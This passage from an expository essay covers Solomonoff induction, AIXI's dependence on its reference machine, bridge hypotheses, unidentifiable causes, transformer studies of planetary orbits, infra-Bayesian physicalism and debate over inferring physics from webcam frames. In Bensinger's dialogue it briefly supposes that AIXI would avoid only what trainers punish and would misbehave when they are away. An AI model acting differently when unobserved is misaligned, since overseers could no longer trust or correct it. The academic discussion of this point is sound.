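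Defenders have two replies. One is to insist on a "natural" machine, one with no odd strings built in. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest calling a machine natural if a short program can imitate it on an agreed reference machine, but they admit that no reference machine has been agreed on and that choosing the most natural one would be circular.

The other reply is that the choice of machine eventually stops mattering. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, sets out this argument before criticising it. Mixtures based on different machines dominate each other, so they agree about which events have probability zero. A theorem from 1962 then implies that as two learners using such mixtures see the same data, the largest difference between their probabilities for future events almost surely shrinks to zero. This argument works for a learner with a long history, but it does little for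 one that has just been switched on, which is when being told about the sensor would help most.

For a learner that acts, the choice of machine can matter forever. Leike and Hutter construct a machine that reads the first m bits of every program as a mask and uses it to scramble the agent's first m actions, as a one-time pad scrambles a message. All masks are equally likely, so AIXI, the ideal agent, rates every action equally for a lifetime of m steps.

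Another construction, the "dogmatic" prior, puts most of its weight on a world that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed policy but never gives reward again once it deviates. As long as AIXI expects more than a small threshold of reward from following the policy, it does so, and never sees evidence that deviating wouldn't end its rewards. It can end up predicting only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing. With a threshold of a thousandth of the maximum reward, the machine that defines this prior needs only about ten extra bits to simulate an ordinary one. Those ten bits would add at most ten bits to a pure predictor's loss, but they can keep an agent on the fixed policy permanently.

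According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), AIXI cannot be proved independent of the machine in the way prediction can. Extra exploration helps, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter warn that one agent designed to explore enough has to take actions it expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

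### Neth's dilemma

No computer can calculate M, so anyone using it must approximate it, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that relying on approximations undermines the claim that different learners converge.

His argument uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one the predictor rates more likely. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2.

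Laplace's rule, a classic formula for predicting from frequencies, shows how easily this happens. After n bits, of which k were ones, the rule says the probability that the next bit is a one is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the first bit is 0, this probability is 1/3, so Putnam's recipe makes the next bit 1. The probability is then 1/2, and the recipe makes the next bit 0. The sequence alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, an obvious pattern that Laplace's rule never learns. A better predictor learns this pattern but fails on some other one.

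Two approximations of M can therefore rule out different sequences, in which case the convergence theorem no longer applies. Neth cites a result by Nielsen and Stewart (2018) that such learners must give some probability to disagreeing maximally after seeing the same evidence. Defenders of Solomonoff induction therefore can't have both guaranteed convergence and a method that somebody can use.

Rathmanner and Hutter defend M as a "gold standard" that is useful even though nobody can reach it. Perfect chess would require an impossible search of every possible game, yet Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with a partial search. Another defence is that the learner's real beliefs are those of M, and the approximation is only a tool for reporting them. Neth doubts that a physical system can have an uncomputable prior. He also argues that if defenders instead require all approximations to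 agree on what they rule out, they are assuming more about the world than that it is computable.

Neth's argument refutes the claim that a usable learner could be universal. It weakens the claim about sensors less, because dominance holds for any mixture, including a computable one over a limited list. Two learners that share a model of images and give positive weight to every pixel order will converge on the same predictions. But somebody has to choose the list, and a learner may be unable to learn an encoding that isn't on it.

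### Software and its interpreter

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, objects to the idea of a mind made of software. A program does nothing until hardware runs it. He writes the performance of a system as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ the interpreter that runs it and f₃ the world. Since the result depends on f₂ as well as f₁, he argues that no claim about how well the software performs on its own can be objective. He calls the mistake "computational dualism". Descartes thought that the pineal gland turned mental events into physical ones, and in Bennett's view AI theorists give the interpreter the same role. Like a body, the interpreter determines what effect the program's outputs have in the world.

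Bennett would treat the machine as part of its environment. He begins with the finite set of statements about the world that a particular physical system can express, which he calls its vocabulary. He also replaces simplicity, which depends on how a hypothesis is written, with "weakness", which favours the policy that fits the examples while ruling out as little else as possible. He reports experiments in which weak policies generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of simple ones. His proof that weakness is the best choice assumes that all tasks are equally likely. It also takes the vocabulary as given, so the system's physical design supplies part of what it needs to learn.

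Defenders of the universal mixture can answer that an unknown interpreter is just one more unknown encoding, and that it increases a passive learner's prediction error by no more than its description length. Bennett largely agrees, accepting that for pure prediction a change of machine alters the number of errors only by a constant. His objection applies to agents and relies on Leike and Hutter's results, in which an agent with a bad prior never takes the action that would correct that prior.

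## Can a learner predict its inputs well and still be wrong about what causes them?

The learner in the fifty-fifty climate predicts its readings as well as possible but never finds out whether its sensor is reversed. It already knows the climate, so it only has to learn how its sensor works. A learner that has to discover both the laws of its world and how its senses work can be wrong in many more ways, because an error about one can cancel an error about the other.

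### Cai's coloured patches

Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI safety, illustrated the problem with a toy agent called Cai. Cai sees four patches, each cyan, magenta or yellow, and tries to predict the next four. Its first four views, with one letter per patch, are CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY. Cai believes it is the black tile at the centre of a three-by-three world of tiles. This world is a cellular automaton, a grid that changes by fixed rules. Every tile is black, white or grey, and only tiles that share an edge affect one another. Cai supposes its four patches show the tiles below it, to its left, above it and to its right. It never sees the corner tiles, so it has to infer them.

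Cai needs a bridge hypothesis to get from tiles to colours. In Bensinger's Hypothesis A, black tiles look cyan, white ones yellow and grey ones magenta. This bridge is simple, but the laws that change the tiles then have to be fairly complicated to produce the four views. Hypothesis B has a more complicated bridge and much simpler laws. Both fit everything Cai has seen, but they imply different tiles and different views in the future.

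The same trade-off arises with a water gauge. Suppose a tap adds one unit of water an hour to a tank, and the gauge reads 1, 2, 3, 3, 3. One hypothesis is that the gauge always shows the true level. This keeps the bridge simple, but the laws need an exception, such as an overflow at 3. The other hypothesis is that the level keeps rising, which keeps the laws simple, but then the bridge needs an exception because the gauge can't show more than 3. If someone then shuts the tap and opens a drain that removes one unit an hour, a learner with the first hypothesis expects the gauge to read 2, 1, 0. A learner with the second thinks the tank contains 5 units, so it expects 3, 3, 2.

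Bensinger points out that a learner can go too far in simplifying either its physics or the bridges that link physics to experience. If complex bridges carry no penalty, it can believe that the universe consists of a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of the apricot's atoms to some complex experience. This keeps the physics very simple by putting all the complexity in the bridges. If the learner insists on the simplest possible bridge, it will conclude that the world contains objects shaped exactly like its own sensations, and that it experiences whatever exists. In both cases, the learner has discovered nothing about what lies behind its experiences.

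### How much should a complicated bridge count against a hypothesis?

Solomonoff induction weighs whole programs by their length, so a hypothesis can make up for longer physical laws with a shorter bridge, the part that links the physical world to the learner's inputs. Suppose the true hypothesis needs 1,000 bits for its laws and 20,000 for its bridge, while a false one needs 6,000 and 14,000. The false one is 1,000 bits shorter in total, so it starts with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight. Readings that the two hypotheses predict differently can correct this, but if their predictions never differ, the learner keeps the wrong physics.

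In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview by Filan, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy says she thinks this is a serious flaw. She argues that physicists prefer simple laws, such as those of quantum field theory, but that these laws don't directly describe what a camera will record. A hypothesis must also include the translation from quantum fields to pixels, which is enormously complicated, so she sees little reason to expect the shortest hypothesis to be the true one.

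In her example, someone throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel goes black. The AI might suspect that ordinary physics holds only until all the pixels are black, and that a constant of nature then changes. A physicist would find this absurd, because the law would have to treat one camera differently from everything else in the universe. But "all black" is a very short condition in a program that produces pixels. If the exception takes 20 extra bits, this hypothesis gets about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics, and no reading from before the towel can reduce that share.

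Defenders of Solomonoff induction can reply that a millionth is not much, and that a single towel settles the matter. They can also point to the limit on prediction loss from the previous section. Even if the bridge took a megabyte to describe, not knowing it would add at most about 8 million bits to the loss, which is as much data as the 16-by-16-pixel camera produces in a little over two minutes. That is a good answer if the worry is about ordinary prediction errors. But the limit doesn't help to choose between hypotheses that predict the same readings, and it is little reassurance if the AI can't undo its first error.

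### Causes that the data cannot separate

Statisticians have studied a cleaner version of Cai's problem. Suppose that wind and tide push a buoy around, and a learner receives two readings, x₁ and x₂, of its position. Call the two pushes s₁ and s₂. They are independent, and each follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. The learner doesn't know the angle θ at which the engineer mounted the instrument:

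x₁ = s₁ cos θ − s₂ sin θ

x₂ = s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ

Each reading has variance cos²θ + sin²θ, which is 1 at every angle. The covariance of the readings, which measures how far they vary together, is sin θ cos θ − sin θ cos θ, which is always 0. Means, variances and covariances completely determine a joint normal distribution, so the readings have the same distribution at every θ. On a graph they form a round cloud, which looks the same when rotated. The first reading is pure wind at 0 degrees, an equal mixture of wind and tide at 45 degrees, and pure tide with the sign reversed at 90 degrees. The learner can predict the distribution of the readings perfectly without knowing which angle is correct. A simplicity prior may favour 0 degrees, but the data can't change those odds because they are equally probable at every angle.

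The difficulty arises partly because both pushes follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. If they were evenly spread between fixed limits, the cloud would be a square, and the learner could see how far it had turned. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that for mixtures like this one, which only add and scale the causes, a learner can separate independent causes as long as at most one of them is Gaussian, though it can't determine their order, signs or scales.

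Most senses do more than scale their causes and add them together. A camera, for example, mixes its causes nonlinearly, and with nonlinear mixtures the problem returns whatever distributions the causes have. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that there are always infinitely many sets of independent components that account for the data.

The construction works on any pair of measurements, such as height and weight. It replaces each person's height with its percentile, and each weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The two new numbers are independent, because a person's height doesn't help predict how their weight ranks among people of that height. Together they determine the original measurements. Starting with weight instead, and ranking height among people of equal weight, gives a different pair of independent "causes" that explains the data just as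 well. Neither pair need have anything to do with genes or diet.

Francesco Locatello and colleagues applied this result to modern neural networks in 2019. Many researchers at the time hoped that a network trained on unlabelled images would learn a "disentangled" representation, in which each internal variable tracked a single property, such as an object's colour or size. Locatello and colleagues proved that this is impossible without inductive biases in the network or the data. In their proof, they stretch each true cause until it follows a bell curve, rotate the causes as in the buoy example, and then undo the stretching. The new variables have the same distribution as the true causes, but each depends on all of them. A network that uses the new variables can generate exactly the same images.

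Real networks do have biases, so the team also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images. The random seed and the training settings often mattered more than the choice of method. A network could, by luck, separate colour from size, but the team found no reliable way to identify such well-disentangled models without labels.

### What breaks the tie

The buoy's learner can find the angle if it has data from a second environment. Suppose that in winter the wind's variance rises from 1 to 4 while the tide stays the same. The cloud of readings stretches into an ellipse whose long axis points along the wind. If θ is 30 degrees, the readings now have variances of 3.25 and 1.75 and a covariance of about 1.3. At 0 degrees, the variances would be 4 and 1 and the covariance 0. This works only if the instrument stays the same from summer to winter. If somebody might have remounted it between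 the seasons, the learner can still find the winter angle but not the summer one.

The order of the readings can also help the learner tell the angles apart. Suppose the wind changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 from one reading to the next, while the tide's correlation is only 0.1. At 45 degrees, each reading has a correlation of 0.5 with its own previous value and 0.4 with the other's. At 0 degrees, the readings have correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 with their own previous values and 0 with each other's. If wind and tide were equally persistent, the order of the readings would not distinguish the angles.

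These remedies extend to nonlinear mixtures under stronger conditions. Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka showed in 2016 that a network can recover independent causes if their variability changes enough, and in different enough ways, between stretches of time. Intervening on one cause at a time can also help distinguish between explanations that predict the inputs equally well. Even then, the learner usually recovers each cause without its name or scale. It may isolate the wind perfectly without identifying it as wind or determining that positive numbers mean west.

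### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell raised a more extreme version of this problem in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). He argued that we can know only the structure of what causes our experiences. We can infer that the causes are related to one another in the same pattern as our experiences, but we can't know what they are like in themselves.

The mathematician Max Newman replied to Russell in 1928 that knowing only the structure of the causes behind our experiences is almost no knowledge. Suppose someone infers from her experiences that they have five causes, which some unknown relation links in a chain. The same is true of any five objects, such as five spoons in a drawer. If you list the spoons in any order and count two as related when they are next to each other on the list, this relation links them in a chain. She has therefore learned only that there are five causes. Russell conceded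 in a letter that his claim had been "either false or trivial".

The usual reply is to count only natural relations, such as "is heavier than" or "is to the left of", and exclude relations that someone creates by making a list. Finding that five things form a chain is then a real discovery. Newman anticipated this reply and objected that it requires us to know which relations are natural, and so requires knowledge of more than structure.

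A simplicity prior is one way to separate natural relations from arbitrary ones. Listing a million objects in an arbitrary order takes about 18.5 million bits, whereas a rule such as "order them by weight" takes very few if the learner's model already contains weights. A learner that prefers short descriptions will therefore favour the second kind of relation without being told which relations are natural. But the length of a description again depends on the machine that runs the programs, so this reply succeeds only if the relations the learner can describe briefly are also the ones that matter in the world.

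### A network that predicted orbits

The theorems leave open how often real networks go wrong in this way. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict the positions of planets, as Johannes Kepler did, had also learned the force that explains their motion, as Isaac Newton did. Kepler could predict the positions because he had discovered that planets move in ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force of gravity, and could then also explain many things besides orbits.

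They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. The network had 109 million parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens. It predicted positions in solar systems it had never seen with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect, and could continue an orbit accurately for a long time.

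To test how the network generalised, they then made 100 small datasets of 100 examples each, in which the right answer was a simple function of the planet's true state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and looked at its answers for new orbits. A network that had organised its knowledge around the true state should give similar answers for similar states. These copies often did not, and they often gave similar answers for states that were very different.

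Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the force of gravity. For our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest badly. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, they used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When they gave a much simpler learner the true state, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

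This last comparison is not quite fair to the network. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so the network had little chance of learning that mass from the orbits, while the simpler learner was given it. Vafa and colleagues partly corrected for this. For the solar-system test, they rescaled the forces so that the mass dropped out. In the larger test, they gave the network two true force values from each new system, which are enough to work out the scale. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move, but it did no better. The missing mass can't explain all of the failure, although it makes the strange formulas less surprising.

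A test with the board game Othello suggests that such networks instead learn only what their prediction task requires. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves, and then trained one of them to reconstruct the board. It often put pieces of the wrong colour on some squares, but the legal moves on its wrong board were often exactly those on the real one, so it could predict which moves could come next without getting every piece right.

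They also gave three leading language models of 2025 a smaller version of the force test. Each model saw 450 positions of a planet and ten true force values, and had to fill in the other values without being told they were forces. Most of the results were poor, although the training text of all three models contained Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, and developers have since released much stronger models.

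### Why the network missed gravity

A follow-up paper, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. The network treated each of the 7,000 bins as a separate symbol with a random initial code, so it started with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Like the learner with scrambled pixels, it had to learn the layout of its own sensor, and it did so only roughly. In the trained network, the best linear readout of a coordinate from the internal codes had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Without exact positions, a network can't calculate the distance between objects, which it needs to calculate gravity.

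Liu and colleagues trained new networks that received the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added some noise during training so that small errors would not build up. These networks predicted orbits better than ones that used bins, but they still didn't learn Newton's law. When a network was given 100 earlier positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. The network was predicting orbits as Kepler did, by fitting a curve to the whole orbit and extending it.

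When they let it see only the last two positions, the figures swapped, with the force now readable at an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9. But the networks with a longer memory made better predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Choosing between the networks by prediction error would therefore have meant choosing one without Newton's law.

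Liu and colleagues conclude that simple inductive biases determine which kind of model a network learns. The bias in this case was strong because the network received only two positions. With a fixed time step, the next position is roughly twice the current position, minus the previous one, plus a term for acceleration. The network therefore had almost nothing left to learn except the acceleration, which in this simulation is the force per unit of mass. The experimenters knew that two positions were enough because they already knew Newton's law. They also used simpler orbits than Vafa and colleagues did, and they measured which quantities they could read out of a network, which the network may not use, instead of how well it handled new tasks.

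Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover the law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. So far, networks have found the force when people set up the problem in a way that favored finding it.

### A learner inside the world

All these learners are modelled as separate from the world they observe. But a real learner runs on a computer that is part of the world, so its own hardware is among the causes of its inputs. Naturalised induction is the problem of how such a learner should reason. AIXI can't consider the hypothesis that it is an object in the world it observes.

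Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* traces this to the only way AIXI can connect an environment to its experience, which is to assume that it senses whatever the environment's program outputs. Bensinger calls this assumption a bridge axiom because no evidence can change it. AIXI therefore can't consider the hypothesis that its experiences are identical with some electrical activity in a particular machine. It might learn every detail of how that machine works and still predict that its experiences will continue after an anvil crushes the machine.

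Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, suggests several repairs. One is for trainers to reduce AIXI's reward whenever it lifts an anvil above its head. Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn to avoid what its trainers punish rather than what would destroy it, and would learn that nobody punishes it when the trainers are away. Xia then proposes adding programs that stop, to represent death. Bensinger replies that a program that produces everything AIXI has seen so far and then stops is longer than one that continues, so AIXI would always give death too low a probability.

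AIXI's mathematics supports Xia's position a little more than the dialogue suggests. In 2016, Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter pointed out that AIXI's usual hypotheses already include programs that stop producing output. One can read the share of probability given to these programs as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying. But they also proved that AIXI becomes more confident of its survival the longer it survives, which is close to what Bensinger feared.

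Xia's best argument is that if a learner that understood its place in the world predicted its inputs better, some program on AIXI's list would reason the same way, and AIXI would come to rely on it. Bensinger replies that AIXI could identify that program only by its predictive record, and that before the anvil falls, programs with no concept of damage have equally good records. Xia also objects that Bensinger has no mathematics to show that his alternative, a prior that favours simple universes with simple bridges, would do any better, and Bensinger accepts this.

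### Does a learner need bridge rules at all?

Some critics think, contrary to Bensinger, that a learner doesn't need to divide a hypothesis into a world and a bridge. A complete hypothesis only has to give the probability of each sensor reading. The division may be useful, especially if the learner has special hardware for modelling objects, but the learner could divide the same predictions in endless other ways or not at all. An AIXI hypothesis might simulate a whole universe, find the robot's camera in it and output what the camera records. The last two steps are a bridge that is already part of the hypothesis, so it doesn't have to be added separately.

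The critics are right about prediction. The learner with the water gauge could predict its readings with a single rule for the gauge, without modeling tanks or water. Modeling the water separately starts to matter when the learner has a goal beyond its readings. To keep 3 units of water in the tank, it has to know whether a reading of 3 means 3 units or 5, and a rule about the gauge alone doesn't contain the answer. Bensinger makes a similar point about AI systems in general. AIXI's reward is one of its inputs, but people mostly want machines to achieve things in the world.

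Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy created with Alexander Appel, is the most developed attempt to do without separate bridge rules. Its hypotheses describe the universe from the outside. The agent knows its own program's source code and looks for places in each hypothetical universe where that program is running. If a universe contains a computer running the program on a certain input, the agent expects to see that input.

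This requires a definition of when a universe is running a program. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical world and about what every computer program would output. As Kosoy explained to Filan, the universe is running a program if the physical world would look different if the program's output were different. Suppose a computer is displaying the hundredth digit of π. If that digit were different, the screen would look different, so the universe is running a program that calculates it. A rock beside the computer would look the same either way, so it is no evidence that anything is calculating π.

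To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room, the agent considers its own program with a red room as input. It compares the world in which the program's output is "raise the left hand" with the world in which it is "raise the right hand". The agent should expect to see a red room only if the two worlds differ, because a difference means that something in that universe is running its program on a red room. If the two outputs give overlapping ranges of possible worlds, the amount of overlap determines how probable the red room is. Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform does this calculation for all programs at once. With this method, a law that changed physics when one camera went dark would be very long, as it is for a physicist.

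The "infra-Bayesian" part addresses the fact that an agent inside the universe can't store a full model of it. Kosoy and Appel let a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst-case result across the set. They also need these sets to make sense of the question about π, because an agent that was certain of the digit could not meaningfully compare how the world would look with different digits.

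In this framework, the agent can never be sure that a program isn't running at some level its physics leaves out, however detailed that physics is. Because the agent plans for the worst case, it gains nothing by preferring that a program not run, so its goals can only favour more programs running. Such an agent could want there to be happy people, but could not want an end to a computation that amounts to someone suffering. Kosoy calls this principle the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the theory. She also told Filan that her original article with Appel proved no limits on how much such an agent would lose while it learned, although she thought some simple ones were within reach.

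The agent needs its own source code but not a description of its camera. Kosoy considers needing the source code a small demand, since a programmer can write a program that reproduces its own text.

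## How much physics can be inferred from a few frames of video?

The network that missed the law of gravity had trained on millions of simulated solar systems. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky considers a far better reasoner with far less data. He claims that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. People have argued about this claim since 2008, partly because they read it in two ways.

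On the weaker reading, the theory only has to be somewhere on the learner's list of hypotheses. This is nearly trivial for a Solomonoff learner, which lists every computable hypothesis before the first frame arrives. On the stronger reading, the frames make the theory a prominent candidate. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal attacked the stronger reading in 2023 in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* There, titotal points out that a monkey at a typewriter could write down Newton's equation for gravity without deducing anything. Yudkowsky's wording falls between the two readings. He wrote that the theory would be "under direct consideration", which is more than being on an endless list, but he allowed that Newton's theory might rank higher.

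### What three frames measure

A falling apple speeds up steadily. At 30 frames a second, gravity makes each step between frames about 1.1 cm longer than the one before, because 9.8 m/s² × (1/30 s)² is 0.0109 m. If someone lets go of the apple just as the camera takes the first frame, it has fallen 0.5 cm by the second frame and 2.2 cm by the third. The two steps are 0.5 cm and 1.6 cm long, so three frames give one measurement of how much the steps grow.

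Three frames can't show that the acceleration is constant, because some constant acceleration fits any three heights exactly. A fourth frame could show that it isn't constant.

The webcam also records pixels instead of centimetres. Suppose its picture is 640 pixels wide and covers an angle of 60 degrees. An 8 cm apple one metre away is then about 44 pixels wide, and its steps grow by about 6 pixels a frame. If the learner can locate the apple to within a quarter of a pixel, it knows that figure to about 10%. But very different scenes would produce the same pixels:

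| Width of apple | Distance from camera | Time between frames | Strength of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cm | 1 m | 1/30 s | 9.8 m/s² |
| 80 cm | 10 m | 1/30 s | 98 m/s² |
| 0.8 cm | 10 cm | 1/30 s | 0.98 m/s² |
| 8 cm | 1 m | 1/60 s | 39 m/s² |

If everything in a scene becomes ten times as large and ten times as far away, the picture stays the same. The learner can work out that the steps grow by about 0.14 apple-widths per frame, but it can't convert this into metres and seconds without knowing the size of something in the picture and the time between frames. A person watching the video can make the conversion because people know how big apples are.

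The bent blade of grass has the same problem. How far a blade droops depends on its weight relative to its stiffness, so a stiff blade in strong gravity can have exactly the same curve as a floppy one in weak gravity.

The motion itself can contribute little information. Picking out one pixel in a 640 by 480 picture takes about 18 bits, so a law that predicts the apple's position to the nearest pixel saves the learner at most about 18 bits a frame. With three frames it saves next to nothing, because the learner needs the first two positions to find the apple's speed and the third to find its acceleration. A commenter on titotal's post cites an estimate by Yudkowsky that the laws of physics take only about 500 bits to describe. Even on that generous estimate, the learner would need about 28 more frames before the laws saved as many bits as they take to describe. A rule that things accelerate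 downwards at a constant rate would save just as many bits and take far fewer to describe.

### Rivals that predict the same frames

titotal lists several such rules. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, an unseen property like electric charge might draw objects down, or objects might simply accelerate until something stops them. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the learner has to suppose that a body about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in view lies out of sight, with its centre millions of times further away than the apple. titotal thinks that Ockham's razor counts heavily against that.

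Newton's law says that two falling apples attract each other, but the attraction is so small that a video shows them falling side by side at the same rate, which at first looks like evidence against the law. titotal's figure for the attraction is too low, but the correct one still supports the argument. Two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, pull on each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which accelerates each at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². In ten seconds each would move 1.3 nanometres, roughly the width of a dozen hydrogen atoms. Alone in empty space, they would take about 30 hours to meet, not the five days that titotal gives. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple about seven billion times as hard as the other apple does.

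More footage would not necessarily average out the wind, because two apples side by side change the flow of air around each other, which could push them together in every video. Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed balls of about 160 kg, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal argues more generally that physicists learned the laws by isolating one variable at a time, which requires apparatus built for that purpose.

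The webcam also could not show how gravity depends on distance. Raising the apple by a metre weakens the Earth's pull by about 3 parts in 10 million, so the picture would look the same if gravity weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square.

General relativity is further out of reach. Near the Earth's surface, its predictions for a falling apple differ from Newton's by about one part in a billion. Over the 1.1 cm by which the steps grow, that is less than a tenth of the width of an atom, and one pixel covers nearly 2 mm. Astronomers found the first evidence for the difference in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. (titotal gives 38, which was Urbain Le Verrier's estimate in 1859.) This extra shift of about a hundredth of a degree a century took generations of telescope observations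 to establish.

Constant acceleration, Newtonian gravity and general relativity all give the same probability to the three frames, so the frames cannot change a Bayesian learner's odds between them. The frames can raise the probability of all three by ruling out worlds in which objects vanish or drift at constant speed. But if general relativity takes 100 more bits to describe than a rival that predicts the same pixels, it starts with 2¹⁰⁰ times less weight than the rival, and the frames don't change that ratio. The stronger reading of Yudkowsky's claim therefore depends much more on how simple general relativity is than on the video of the apple.

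### Is general relativity simple?

titotal's critics make their best case on this point. One of them, in a long exchange below the post, argues that titotal treats Newton's theory as the default for no good reason. Both theories predict that gravity follows an inverse-square law, at least very nearly, so seeing such a law favours neither. Newton's version may look simpler only because people learn flat geometry first. A mind as familiar with curved spaces as we are with flat ones might find Einstein's equation, which fits on one line, just as natural.

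titotal replies that Newton's law takes fewer symbols, and that anyone programming a falling apple would use neither theory, only a constant downward pull. The critic answers that this confuses two kinds of simplicity. A law can be short to state and still very slow to calculate with, and a Solomonoff learner only counts the length. That is a fair answer about Newton and Einstein, but it doesn't remove the constant pull, which is short by either standard.

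The two then come close to agreeing. titotal accepts that general relativity may be the simplest theory for someone who knows what Einstein knew, including the laws of electricity and magnetism and the evidence that light always travels at the same speed. The critic agrees that the theory is much more natural with that evidence than without it, and declines to defend the three-frame claim.

One of titotal's alternative explanations for the falling apple, that the camera is aboard a spaceship accelerating upwards, supports Yudkowsky's case more than titotal allows. Einstein began from the same idea in 1907. He reasoned that someone shut in a small room cannot tell steady acceleration from gravity, and he took that as a clue to what gravity is. A reasoner that wondered why everything in the video falls alike could have the same idea very early. It would still need a reason to think that the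 speed of light is a limit, and the video contains no direct sign of that. Light crosses a three-metre room in ten billionths of a second, about one three-millionth of the time between frames.

### What the rest of the picture adds

Several commenters object that titotal focuses on the apple's path, though the picture contains far more information. Three uncompressed colour frames from this webcam hold about 22 million bits, tens of thousands of times the supposed length of the laws of physics. One commenter argues that a couple of megabytes would be more than AIXI needs.

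A learner could probably work out a good deal of geometry and optics from a few frames. titotal agrees that two frames could be enough to discover that the world has three dimensions. If the apple turns slightly between them, marks near its centre move further across the picture than marks near its edge, and some marks disappear on one side while others appear on the opposite side. A solid object turning in space explains both effects. Commenters add that shading reveals dents in the surface and that shadows reveal where the light comes from.

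But the number of bits in a picture is a poor measure of how much physics it contains. titotal's example is a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with the lens cap on, which records no more of the world than a toy camera would. Even in daylight, most of the bits describe the spots on one apple or the random noise in one sensor, which no law of physics would predict.

Light offers the most promising route. One commenter suggested that a superintelligence with the apple's full spectrum might identify the water in the apple and begin to work out some chemistry. But a webcam records only three totals, one for the light passing through each of three coloured filters. Describing visible light from 400 to 700 nanometres in steps of 10 takes 31 numbers, 28 more than the webcam provides, and the learner has not been told what the filters let through. The commenter agreed that this makes the problem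 much harder.

At the end of the post, titotal reveals that its two pictures, an apple and a field of grass, are computer graphics made by software that contained no theory of gravity. Nobody could have deduced general relativity from them. A photograph might contain traces of physics that a drawing lacks, so the example doesn't settle what a real webcam would show. But a learner that knows only its inputs can't rule out that somebody drew them, so that remains a rival explanation. One critic replies that a program able to draw a convincing apple would be longer than the laws of physics, but the laws alone don't produce a picture of an apple either. The learner also has to describe the apple, the light and the camera.

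### How much did people do for the machine?

An earlier part of the dispute was about a real program. *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* (SforSingularity, 2009) proposed work by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson at Cornell University as a proof of concept for Yudkowsky's claim. Their program took measurements of moving objects such as pendulums and found quantities that stay constant as the objects move, like total energy. SforSingularity estimated that the same search would take a person years by hand.

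A commenter, Silas Barta, replied that the researchers had already done most of the thinking. They had reduced the raw images to a few positions and velocities, picked heavy objects and short runs so that air resistance had little effect, and set the program to search for quantities that don't change. He compared this to giving a machine 89 of the 90 bits of the right answer and then admiring it for finding the last one. Yudkowsky called the program "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo" and agreed that it did not support his claim.

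Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, examines the extent of that help in *Automating the foundations of physics, starting from the experiments* (2016). He imagines a teacher, Tatyana, and a brilliant but sceptical student, Sonya, who trusts her eyes and common sense but wants experimental evidence for every claim in physics and a justification for every instrument. Sonya's task is far easier than that of past scientists, because Tatyana chooses the experiments and explains the concepts. Tatyana knows, for instance, that the link between the moon and the tides is worth a lesson, while the exact height of the tide in each harbour is too complicated to help.

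Davis doubts that Tatyana could present only the experiments and leave the theory to Sonya. A coherent description of an experiment uses concepts from earlier theories, and he thinks a theory-free language may be impossible. A webcam avoids this difficulty because pixels need no vocabulary, but the learner then has to discover which parts of the stream amount to an experiment. Davis also notes that the equation of gravity is only a differential equation to someone who doesn't know how it shows up in spring scales, falling objects, tides and stars. A superintelligence that found Einstein's equation on its list would still have to connect it to the red patch moving down the screen.

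### Files without labels

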